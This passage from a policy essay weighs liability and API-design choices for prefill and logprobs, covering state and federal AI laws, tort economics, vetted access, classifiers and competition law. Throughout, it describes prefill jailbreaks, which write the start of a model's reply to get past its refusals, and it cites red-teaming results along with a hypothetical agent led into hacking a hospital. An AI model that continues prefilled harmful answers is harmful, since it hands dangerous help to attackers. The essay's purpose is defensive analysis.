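California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes retraining, but the developer must have used that much computing power itself. A company that only calls an API isn't covered, whatever it lets its users do.

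California puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. The state doesn't tell them which API features to offer. But if a developer promised in its framework to test its safeguards against jailbreaks and then released prefill without testing it, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

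The stranger's injury would almost certainly be too small to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which defines one as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. A provider might try to use the second exclusion against an app company, but it would struggle if its model wrote the instructions.

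New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers large frontier developers. It will require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could usefully check whether a company's models still refuse harmful requests when customers use its API features. Neither law imposes duties on a company merely for building a product on another company's frontier model.

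California added two more laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent safety assessments and audits, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, but it would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

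### The senators' proposal on makers and users

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that existing liability law would work better, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But it is unclear how existing law divides responsibility between the company that designs a model and the people who use it.

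At a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into government and company systems, Republican senator Josh Hawley argued that agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should answer for the damage. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), his plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The next day he and Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it as still planned.

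The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), it would set separate liability tests for operators and developers of AI agents. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges and civil claims.

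The test for developers is the stricter of the two, because a developer could be liable for something it should have known about but didn't. Suppose a company sells an agent that lets users rewrite its earlier messages. A user inserts a message in which the agent has agreed to break into a hospital's network, and the agent then does it. The user plainly knew what they were doing. The model provider would have to defend its safeguards, including its decision to accept rewritten messages without checking what the agent did next. The company selling the agent might avoid liability if it was careless but didn't know, unless a court decided that building the product made it a developer too.

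The bill wouldn't help the stranger in the writing-app case, who was hurt by instructions rather than by hacking. Other proposals go further. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that Congress should make both developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Under a rule like that, a provider couldn't defend itself by showing that its decision to offer prefill was reasonable.

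## Who should bear the loss when several companies could have prevented it?

The loss should generally fall on the company that could have prevented it most cheaply. For prefill on a closed model, that is often the model provider, because one control in its API covers every app built on the model. But if a few apps cause most of the harm, the companies that run them should take precautions too. Any such rule also depends on the responsible company being able to afford to pay, and small deployers often can't. Some reform proposals would protect model developers from claims over misuse, while others would make developers pay even when they had been careful.

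### Four reasons to make a company pay

In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. That often means charging the loss to whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, even if somebody else behaved worse. In the writing-app example, the user behaved worst, but the threat of damages is unlikely to deter someone already planning a crime. The app company could have checked its continued replies with a classifier, and the provider could have done the same for all its customers at once.

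The burden of a precaution includes the harmless uses it prevents. A provider's classifier can't easily distinguish a fictional poisoner from a real one, and its mistakes affect every app. The app company can adjust its own classifier for crime fiction, so its precaution may block fewer harmless requests from novelists.

A second reason to make a company bear the loss is that it controlled the feature. Both companies did, since the provider could have rejected prefills and the app company could have left out the button. Control is therefore more useful for ruling companies out than for choosing between those that remain. A cloud platform that only follows the provider's settings can usually be ruled out, as the developer of an open-weight model can be once someone else is running the model.

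The provider and the app company know different things about the risk. The provider knows the model best, because it can measure how often refusals fail after a prefill and watch for attacks across thousands of apps. The app company knows whether its users are published crime writers or anonymous teenagers, and it receives their complaints. But knowledge is easy to share. A provider can give the app company much of what it needs by publishing its test results, so keeping them secret weakens the provider's case for leaving the loss with the app company.

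The remaining reason is profit. A company that earns money from a risk should, in fairness, pay for the harm. Suppose the app takes $200,000 a year from subscribers and pays $30,000 of it to the provider. By this reasoning, the provider should bear only a small part of a $2 million loss, even though it may have been best placed to prevent the injury.

When these reasons conflict, the loss should usually fall on the company that could have prevented it most cheaply, because the direct purpose of that rule is to have fewer people hurt. Control and knowledge matter mostly as evidence of which company could have acted cheaply. If neither company could have prevented the loss at a sensible cost, it is reasonable to divide it according to how much each profited.

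With logprobs there is hardly any conflict. The provider decides whether to return them, knows better than anyone what they reveal, and earns money from the requests. If a competitor uses logprobs to copy the model, there is little reason to make a deployer share the provider's loss, unless the deployer helped with the copying.

### An illustration with fifty apps

In this invented example, fifty apps offer the public a prefill button that uses the same closed model, and misuse of the button causes $2 million of expected harm a year. The provider can add a control that costs $400,000 a year and prevents 70% of the harm. That saves $1.4 million, for a net gain of $1 million a year.

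Harm of $600,000 remains. If each of the fifty app companies added its own control for $20,000, they would spend $1 million to prevent 60% of that harm, or $360,000. Requiring controls everywhere would therefore cost $640,000 more than it saved.

Now suppose that five of the apps account for nine-tenths of the harm. Controls at those five would cost $100,000 and prevent $324,000 of the remaining harm, so they are worth having. Controls at the other forty-five would cost $900,000 and prevent $36,000.

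| Controls in place | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider only | $400,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| All fifty apps only | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $200,000 |
| Provider and all fifty apps | $1,400,000 | $1,760,000 | $360,000 |
| Five riskiest apps only | $100,000 | $1,080,000 | $980,000 |
| Provider and five riskiest apps | $500,000 | $1,724,000 | $1,224,000 |

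The five riskiest apps acting alone do almost as well as the provider, at a quarter of the cost. Looking for a single cheapest avoider would therefore miss the best result, in which the provider and those five apps all act. Courts applying negligence law can in principle produce that result by judging whether each company's precautions were reasonable given what the others were doing.

The provider's control is worth having if it prevents more than 20% of the harm, so that conclusion holds even if the 70% estimate is much too high. However, controls at all fifty apps also become worthwhile once the total expected harm passes about $5.6 million a year, which is possible if the model can help with something much worse than an ordinary assault.

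Two other assumptions are weaker. The app companies' controls catch 60% of what the provider misses only if they work differently from the provider's. If everyone uses the same classifier, the second check will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. The provider's $1 million gain also excludes the value of harmless uses, and it disappears if the control blocks fiction worth more than $1 million to novelists.

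Someone also has to identify the five risky apps before anyone gets hurt. The provider is the natural choice because it can compare traffic from all fifty apps, while each app company sees only its own.

The provider is also better placed to organise the precautions. If the app companies bore the whole loss, the provider's control would save each of them $28,000 a year on average. No company would pay $400,000 to save that much, and to split the cost at $8,000 each, all fifty would have to find each other and agree. A provider that bore the loss could buy the control and raise its prices. It could also require the five risky apps to add classifiers as a condition of access.

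Providers' standard contracts work against this. If the app companies have promised to cover the provider's losses and can afford to, the provider saves little by adding the control, even though the control is the best single precaution available. The provider may still add it to protect its reputation.

### Companies that can't pay

Liability deters only companies with enough to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. People in this position tend to take too little care and to take up risky activities they would avoid if they expected to pay for all the harm.

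The writing-app company may be in the same position. In the earlier product liability example, a $10,000 classifier was worth buying because it halved a 2% yearly chance of a $2 million injury. But if the company has only $50,000 to lose, the classifier saves it just $500 a year under strict liability.

Negligence gives somewhat better incentives than strict liability, as Shavell shows, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. If courts accepted the classifier as enough care, buying it would remove the company's whole 2% risk of having to pay. A company that looked only at its expected losses would buy the classifier under negligence if it had at least $500,000 to lose, but under strict liability it would need $1 million. A company with $50,000 wouldn't buy it under either rule.

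Much larger companies can run out of money too. Character.AI, which reached a $1 billion valuation in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story republished by Egypt Independent. In a court filing, the company partly blamed "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

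Running costs probably hurt Character.AI more. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on 404 Media's account of the chief executive's declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. That was more than its revenue in its best month. By August it was losing $8–9 million a month.

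An injured person loses out whatever the cause. Character.AI had agreed earlier in the year to settle five cases, including Megan Garcia's, but anyone with an unresolved claim must now compete with the other creditors. The company's statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names two successful bidders. Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the app, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The cash from both bids would cover about five months of losses at the August rate. A court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

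Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows. The new owner could then run the same app, with the same characters, without paying for earlier injuries. This is less unfair than it sounds, because a buyer taking on unknown claims would offer less, leaving creditors less to share.

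Character.AI had also cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. Garcia could sue Google as well as Character.AI because Google had been unusually closely involved with the original technology. Someone injured by an app that runs a freely downloaded model may find no company worth suing besides the app's developer.

### Joint liability and compulsory insurance

In an American state where each company owes only its own share, a provider that is 30% to blame for a $2 million injury pays $600,000, and the injured stranger could collect at most $50,000 more from the app company. Under joint and several liability, which Europe's new product rules also impose, the provider would have to pay the rest.

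Joint liability is hard on a provider whose share of the fault was small, but it can prevent injuries. Shavell argues that extending liability to someone other than the injurer reduces risk if that party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A provider of a closed model fits this description well. It can refuse access to an app with no classifier, watch for repeated misuse, or ask for proof of insurance. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after release, so making it jointly liable would compensate the stranger without making hosted apps much safer.

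Joint liability would also make small customers more expensive to serve. A provider might charge them more or turn them away, including many that would never have hurt anyone.

Insurance could keep those companies in business, but they have little reason to buy it voluntarily. At a fair price, $2 million of cover for the unchecked button costs $40,000 a year, which is 2% of $2 million. The company has only $50,000 to lose, so covering its own loss accounts for just $1,000 of that premium. The other $39,000 would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the stranger.

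A legal requirement to insure would force the company to count those losses. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains that the requirement's effect on safety would depend on what the insurer can see. If the insurer can check for a classifier, it can cut the premium from $40,000 to $20,000 for a company that has one. Spending $10,000 on the classifier then saves $20,000, so the company will buy it. If the insurer can't check, the company pays $40,000 either way and has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer will pay for any injury.

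An insurer could easily confirm that an app has a classifier or requires users to register, but would find it harder to judge whether the company has set the classifier sensibly or reads its users' complaints. Premiums based on visible features would therefore encourage some precautions but not others.

The requirement could also shut out useful businesses. A three-person company with $50,000 may be unable to afford a first-year premium of $40,000, even if novelists would value the app at far more than the expected harm. Partly for this reason, Shavell finds that the best compulsory amount may be well below the full possible loss. Lawmakers could also limit the requirement to riskier products. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), a report on AI liability and insurance in the United States, recommends compulsory cover only for certain AI applications.

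Shavell also mentions public funds that pay victims when the injurer can't. A fund would compensate the stranger without excluding any small company, but it would not encourage companies to use classifiers unless those with risky apps paid more into it than those with safe ones.

### A safe harbour for certified developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes protecting the developers of the most advanced models from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. While certified, a developer would be protected from all tort claims over misuse by others, an arrangement called a "safe harbor". It would lose this protection if its conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly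 negligent.

In the writing-app example, a certified provider that was merely careless about prefill would owe the stranger nothing. The stranger could still sue the app company, but the company has only $50,000.

Ball compares AI to other basic technologies. The victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody expects an electricity company to pay for crimes committed with electricity. He argues that because intelligence is involved in everything people do, almost any misuse of it is foreseeable, and a developer could face unlimited claims. He also thinks plaintiffs sue the wrong defendants. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic and sold mainly to Westerners. If Manus had hurt someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if it had little to do with the injury.

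The Manus example is a fair criticism of joint liability. The comparison with telephones is weaker, because the model wrote instructions for the person who attacked the stranger, while a phone company doesn't write a fraudster's script. Prefill is also a much narrower risk than intelligence in general. A provider can measure how far prefill weakens refusals, so holding it responsible for that one feature wouldn't make it responsible for everything its customers do.

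A more serious objection is that the safe harbour removes the threat of damages from the company with the best single precaution in the illustration. The private bodies compete for developers' business, so a developer might choose the most lenient one and never add the $400,000 control. Ball anticipates this by letting the commission revoke the licence of a private body that behaves negligently, in which case every developer it certified loses protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. Certification also takes effect before anyone is injured, so a standard that required checks on prefilled replies could protect people who would never have sued.

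That is a good answer on prevention, if the commission is willing to take protection away from careful developers because one competitor was careless. It doesn't help the stranger, who still has a $2 million injury and a defendant with $50,000. Ball points out that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American scheme for vaccine injuries. But his seven-point outline includes no compensation scheme for the people whose claims it would block. Adding one, paid for by certified developers, would make the proposal much easier to defend.

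He also suggests milder versions. The protection could stop at a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, though the stranger's claim would still fall below it. Or the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let the injured person prove otherwise. The stranger already has to prove carelessness in a negligence claim, so this second version would take less away from the stranger, depending on how much evidence courts required to overturn the presumption.

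### Strict liability for developers

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for moving the law in the opposite direction, so that frontier AI developers would have to pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. The law already applies this rule to uncommon activities that remain very risky even when people are careful, such as keeping a pet tiger. If a neighbour's tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour has to pay however careful they were. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two weaknesses in current law: injured people have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

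The tiger is a poor comparison for prefill, which thousands of programmers use to get clean data. The illustration offers a better argument for strict liability. After the provider and the five riskiest apps have taken every worthwhile precaution, $276,000 of harm remains each year. Under negligence, the companies owe nothing because they behaved reasonably, so strangers bear that loss.

Who pays for the remaining harm also affects whether the companies keep offering the feature. Keeping it costs $776,000 a year, including $500,000 for precautions and $276,000 in remaining harm. If harmless users value it at $600,000, society would be better off without it. Companies that pay only for the precautions can still make money and will keep it, but they will withdraw it if they must also pay for the harm.

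Strict liability can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose harmless users value the feature at $1.5 million but the companies can collect only $600,000 from them. The companies would withdraw a feature worth nearly twice its full cost. Supporters can reply that APIs already charge by the token, so a provider could charge extra for prefilled requests and recover more of that value. That works for closed models, but the developer of a free open-weight model collects nothing when people use it, so strict liability might lead it to stop publishing models. Ball thinks even negligence law could have this effect, because a court could always point to a safeguard that a closed model would have had.

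Strict liability also works worse than other liability rules against companies that can't pay damages, so it suits a wealthy model provider better than a three-person app company, unless the app company has to carry insurance. Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. *Insuring emerging risks* proposes limiting strict liability to a subset of AI harms, which would partly address the concern that useful features would disappear.

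Weil is mainly concerned with disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. A developer that might cause $1 trillion of harm, like Shavell's person with $30,000, could not pay for all of it. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. If the writing app had helped someone make a pathogen that injured one person but could have killed thousands, the provider might owe much more than that person's losses.

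Courts would have to put a figure on a catastrophe that never happened, which Weil calls a "formidable epistemic challenge" in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. He replies that the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected, so that developers gain most from precautions that reduce both. A developer would then probably gain more from a classifier that catches requests about pathogens than from a rule that made the app refuse only the exact request from the last lawsuit.

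## Should the features be withdrawn, restricted or left open?

Restricting prefill looks better than banning it. A provider can offer it to ordinary developers if a classifier checks the output, and keep the unchecked version for vetted customers. The main risk with logprobs is that they help others copy the model, which a provider can reduce by returning fewer of them. Neither policy affects open-weight models, and competitors who agreed to drop a feature could break competition law.

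### The proposal that everyone drop prefill

In 2025, an OpenAI employee urged Anthropic to reject prefills, which it began doing the following year. The exchange took place in *evhub's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Evan Hubinger ("evhub") had asked what Anthropic should do differently. He led a team there whose job included looking for the company's own safety mistakes.

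In *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, Sanders, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that prefill is a known way to get past refusals and that no model resists it perfectly. OpenAI disabled prefill for safety, Sanders said, although customers loved the extra control. If every major provider disabled it, none would lose customers to a rival that still offered it. Sanders thought this "race to top" was plausible, but worried that the longer some companies held out, the more likely the others were to relax their own settings.

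Sanders proposed stopping only prefill, in which a caller writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. Callers could still have invented a complete earlier answer from the model, which OpenAI allowed. Sanders also accepted that prefill might add little to what attackers could already do by other means.

One participant objected that the change would add too little protection to be worth making. They doubted that companies should prioritize resistance to misuse over other safety work, except as practice for later problems, and tentatively favoured giving the public access to models with no trained refusals. But they accepted that companies would probably need strong resistance once models could give more help to someone making a biological weapon. OpenAI now limits GPT-6 Rosalind, its specialist biology model, to approved organizations, so it evidently thinks some models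 already need access controls. The objection is still a good one for a small model used mainly to sort emails.

Anthropic's side replied that "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill". Anthropic runs these classifiers around Claude to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Another participant answered that Anthropic's public test of them seemed to allow only one turn of prefill, while real attackers typically invent hundreds.

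Anthropic has since dropped prefill from its newer models, and OpenAI still doesn't offer it. This is what Sanders wanted, though Anthropic attributes its decision to its models' better grasp of instructions. DeepSeek and Mistral still offer prefill. Callers can also still invent whole earlier answers in requests to Anthropic and OpenAI, a weakness that Sanders's proposal didn't cover.

### What developers lose

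The article on API design that O'Reilly republished argues for giving developers more control. Its author says people blame models for unreliable answers when some of the fault lies with APIs that hide controls every language model has.

Prefill allows partial regeneration, in which the software keeps the good part of an answer and has the model rewrite the rest. Suppose a clinic's software asks a model to list ten medicines from a patient's notes, and a pharmacist checking from the top finds a mistake in the seventh line. With prefill, the software can keep the first six lines and have the model continue from there. Without it, the model may have to write all ten again. If each new line has an independent 2% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 18% for ten new lines and 8% for four.

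The developer could also request the seventh line alone and insert it with ordinary code. That works for a list, but not for a story in which everything after the corrected sentence depends on it. So prefill is useful here, though less useful than the article implies for the structured data most businesses want.

Logprobs are harder to replace. A shop that can't see them could ask the model the same yes-or-no question twenty times and use the share of each answer as an estimate. For a model split 55 to 45, that estimate would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and the shop would have to pay for twenty answers. A distiller can use the same method, so withholding logprobs makes both honest classification and copying more expensive.

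The article calls for providers to return at least the top 20 logprobs for the entire output, including the model's reasoning. A distiller would want almost exactly the same data. The shop needs only two numbers for one word, so a provider could return a few logprobs for very short answers and none for long ones. A distiller could still collect logprobs one token at a time, but a thousand-token answer would then take about a thousand requests, which would be fairly conspicuous.

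This compromise may not work for models that reason before they answer, because the logprobs of their final answers can fail to reflect their uncertainty. Logprobs for the reasoning might help developers, but they would also help distillers, so the interests of developers and providers conflict here. Developers can avoid the problem by using a model that can answer without reasoning for classification, with some loss of ability.

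The author concedes that prefill gives attackers another way in, but answers that companies can screen for it with the classifiers they already run. That is a good answer if the classifiers work. The author also suggests putting the advanced controls on a separate endpoint, an address where developers send a particular kind of request. Google and OpenAI already run several. In October 2026, OpenAI added one, the Decisions API, that returns answers only in a fixed format. A separate endpoint wouldn't be safer in itself, since attackers can call it too, but the provider could attach conditions to it without imposing them on everyone else.

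Withdrawing prefill also hinders outside safety researchers. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues write in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that studies of alignment and jailbreaking often rely on writing part of the model's output. Anthropic can still do this with its own models, but outside researchers can't do it through the public API, which makes it harder for them to check what Anthropic reports.

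### Off by default

The mildest restriction is to leave prefill off by default and let developers turn it on. This should be an account setting rather than an option in each request, because software such as LiteLLM could turn on a request option without the developer noticing.

Developers would lose a few minutes and the provider would have to build a settings page. But the provider could then show a warning when developers decide whether to enable prefilling. The warning would say that prefilled requests get past refusals more often and that developers should check the output before showing it to the public. An app company that clicked through it could hardly claim later that it had not been told of the risk.

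A determined attacker would turn prefill on too, so leaving it off by default mainly protects against carelessness. The provider could measure whether it does by counting the accounts that turn prefill on and then never use it deliberately. The default has achieved nothing if nearly everyone turns prefill on to clear an error message.

### Access for vetted customers

Another approach is to relax safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose have been checked, and OpenAI has taken this furthest. One of its programmes covers cybersecurity, where the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme's launch on 5 February. By April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and had a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for those it had vetted. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful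 cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

Applicants to Daybreak, OpenAI's current cybersecurity programme, have to supply extra identification and information about their professional use. *Request Daybreak Access* says that OpenAI doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse and also relies on its other safeguards. OpenAI's biology programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is more selective. It is open to select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can hinder beneficial research.

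A provider could offer prefill in the same way, though vetting makes more sense for the dangerous combination, which is prefill with no classifier behind it. Safety researchers and professional testers need that combination, unlike novelists. Vetting every developer who wants clean JSON would be unreasonable, because small companies would wait weeks for permission to start a response with a curly brace, and the provider would pay staff to read thousands of identical applications.

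Vetting may also miss the people who use the writing app, since the provider may know only the company behind it. OpenAI avoids this problem with GPT-6 Rosalind by approving it only for internal research by authorized users. A provider that vets customers for unchecked prefill needs a similar rule. Otherwise, an approved customer with a public app will defeat the purpose of vetting by giving unvetted people access to the feature.

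A good test of a restricted-access programme would be for an outside group to send in applications with invented employers and purposes, and count how many succeed. The rate of misuse among members is a worse measure, because it would be low even if the checks were worthless. Most people who fill in long forms about their employer aren't planning a crime. The provider should also publish how long honest applicants wait and how many of them it turns away, since they bear most of the burden.

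### External safeguards on every route

Classifiers are the most important intermediate practice because the developers' case and Anthropic's forum reply both depend on them. The evidence for them is strong but covers a narrow area.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on many different questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. A later version did about as well on artificial tests and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, the writing app would see 38,000 extra refusals among its 10 million continuations a year. The true figure for a crime-writing app could be higher, or almost zero if its stories rarely involve weapons such as nerve gas.

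*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of testing on a newer system. No attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. This is a good result against someone who needs help with every stage of making a weapon, but it is less reassuring about someone who needs only one answer, because an attack that succeeded on only some of the questions would still count as a failure.

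The classifiers' narrow coverage matters more. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the danger mainly in terms of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker reports that with one model, their team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The stranger in the writing-app example was probably hurt in one of these other ways. A provider that defends prefill by pointing to its classifiers should therefore have to say which harms they cover.

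A classifier for prefilled answers should read the prefill and the model's continuation together. If a user types the first half of a recipe for explosives and the model completes it, a classifier that checks only the second half may pass it as a harmless list of temperatures.

"Every route" means the provider's own API, the cloud platforms, the resellers and any older models still in service. Whoever runs the model on a given route pays for the computing power, and customers have some legitimate requests blocked. It is fairly easy to check whether the practice works by sending the same thousand attacks through each route and comparing the results. If one platform blocks 95% of them and another blocks 60%, attackers will soon move to the second.

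### Testing the configuration that customers buy

A provider can test a model in an ordinary chat and then sell it with prefill, through a host with different filters. The published result then describes a setup that few of the host's customers use. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* found that resistance to attack varies a lot between providers and types of access, and attributed improvements to effort and investment, not to more capable models. A buyer therefore can't assume that a capable new model is well protected.

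The figures in this table are invented, but a provider could publish real ones in the same form:

| What the customer buys | Dangerous requests answered, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Chat without prefill, with classifier | 1 |
| Chat without prefill, no classifier | 4 |
| Prefill, with classifier | 6 |
| Prefill, no classifier | 70 |

The classifier matters far more once an app company adds an "edit the reply and continue" button. For a closed model, the provider should pay for these tests because it can run them once for everybody. For an open-weight model, the host is best placed to run them because it chooses the filters. In both cases, the tests cost little compared with running the service.

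The results could be misleading if the provider tests the wrong attacks. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* covers more than 20 strategies, and some large reasoning models resisted generic prefills but failed against ones tailored to the particular model. A provider that tried only "Sure, here is how" could honestly report a low success rate even if other prefills would work. Outside testers should be able to choose their own attacks and get similar results, which would be the best evidence that the published figures are meaningful. The provider can publish the rates without publishing the attacks.

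### Notice before withdrawal

Companies already give notice when they retire whole models. In August 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down four transcription models. But when a new model drops a feature, developers tend to find out on launch day, as they did with prefill on Claude Opus 4.6 and logprobs on GPT-6 Astra. Earlier notice would help them plan their products.

Providers could publish a list of features they expect to drop, with dates. This would cost them little unless they also had to keep an old model running for longer. They could measure success by counting the requests that fail in the week after the change because a developer was still using the feature.

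Advance notice is more of a problem when a feature is being withdrawn for safety reasons. A six-month notice period gives developers time to adapt, but it also lets attackers use the feature for another six months, which puts people at risk who don't know about the notice period. If a provider discovers that prefill creates a serious vulnerability, it should immediately add a classifier or switch prefill off for new accounts, then give notice of the permanent change. Similarly, announcing an end date for logprobs tells distillers how long they have left to collect them.

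### A channel for reporting weaknesses

App developers, their users and independent researchers are the people most likely to discover that a prefill defeats a particular filter. Most of them have no reason to tell the provider. Anthropic's Usage Policy also discourages reporting because it bans intentionally bypassing safeguards without prior authorization, so a researcher who reports a successful unauthorized attack is admitting to a breach of contract.

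A provider that sets up a reporting channel needs to promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith, stay within stated limits, and keep the details private until there has been time for a fix. The provider pays staff to read the reports, many of which will be worthless, and may also pay rewards. It should pass the useful reports on to companies that host the model, because a weakness in the model will usually be present on every platform that offers it.

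The number of reports is a poor measure of success, since many reports could mean that the reporting channel works well or that the model is terrible. Outsiders can learn more from the time between a report and its fix. Retesting a month later is also more useful than counting reports, because companies sometimes block the exact wording in the report without fixing the weakness.

A record of reports will prove that the company knew about the danger, which may worry lawyers. But a company that avoids learning about problems could still be liable, because negligence law also covers dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered.

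### Open-weight models

Even with these practices in place, anyone can download an open-weight model and prefill its answers on their own computer, which limits how much good any restriction on a closed model can do. If an open-weight model will write the same instructions, being turned away by Anthropic or OpenAI delays an attacker by perhaps an afternoon.

Restrictions on closed models protect people mainly from what open models can't yet do, so they matter most on a provider's strongest model and less on older ones as open models catch up. A provider can reasonably restrict prefill on its best model and leave it available on a small, cheap one, which is roughly what Anthropic did by keeping it on Claude Haiku 4.5 for so long. It can treat logprobs the same way, because few people will go to much trouble to copy a model when they can download an equally good one.

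Withdrawing the features could also leave some users less protected. The O'Reilly article warns that developers who can't get these controls from closed providers may move to open models. If a writing app moves to a host with no classifier, its users have less protection than they would with a provider that offered prefill alongside a classifier. Nobody seems to have measured how many developers have moved for this reason. I suspect few have, since price and quality matter more to most of them, but a provider could find out by asking the customers who leave.

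Makers of open-weight models could train them to change course after a harmful opening. This would make misuse harder for casual users, but someone with the parameters could retrain the model to remove that behavior. Hosts remain the most practical place for controls, because many people who want to use a large open-weight model can't afford the hardware to run it themselves.

### Can competitors agree to drop a feature?

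Sanders's "race to top" doesn't require the companies to agree with each other. Each could drop prefill for its own reasons, as Anthropic did, and competition law generally allows such independent decisions even when they are similar. The companies would risk breaking that law if they promised each other to drop it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both restrict agreements between competitors, including agreements that don't concern prices. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement between AI companies to remove prefill would limit the choices of customers who want it.

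The companies would say they were protecting the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. An agreement about prefill is easier to defend, because the companies would remove one particular hazard and keep competing on everything else, but they would still do better not to rely on a safety argument.

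An agreement among established providers to withhold logprobs would be much riskier, because its main purpose would be to stop other companies from building competing models cheaply. Few regulators would accept it as a safety measure, even though copied models may well have weaker safeguards.

A published standard is safer than a private promise. An independent body could write one with hosts, app companies and researchers. The standard could require a result, such as blocking a given share of prefill attacks, and let each provider choose how to reach it. One provider could remove prefill, while another could check the output. The standard should be voluntary, and nobody should use the meetings to discuss prices or launch plans. Legislators could also impose the requirement, in which case the companies would not need to agree on anything.

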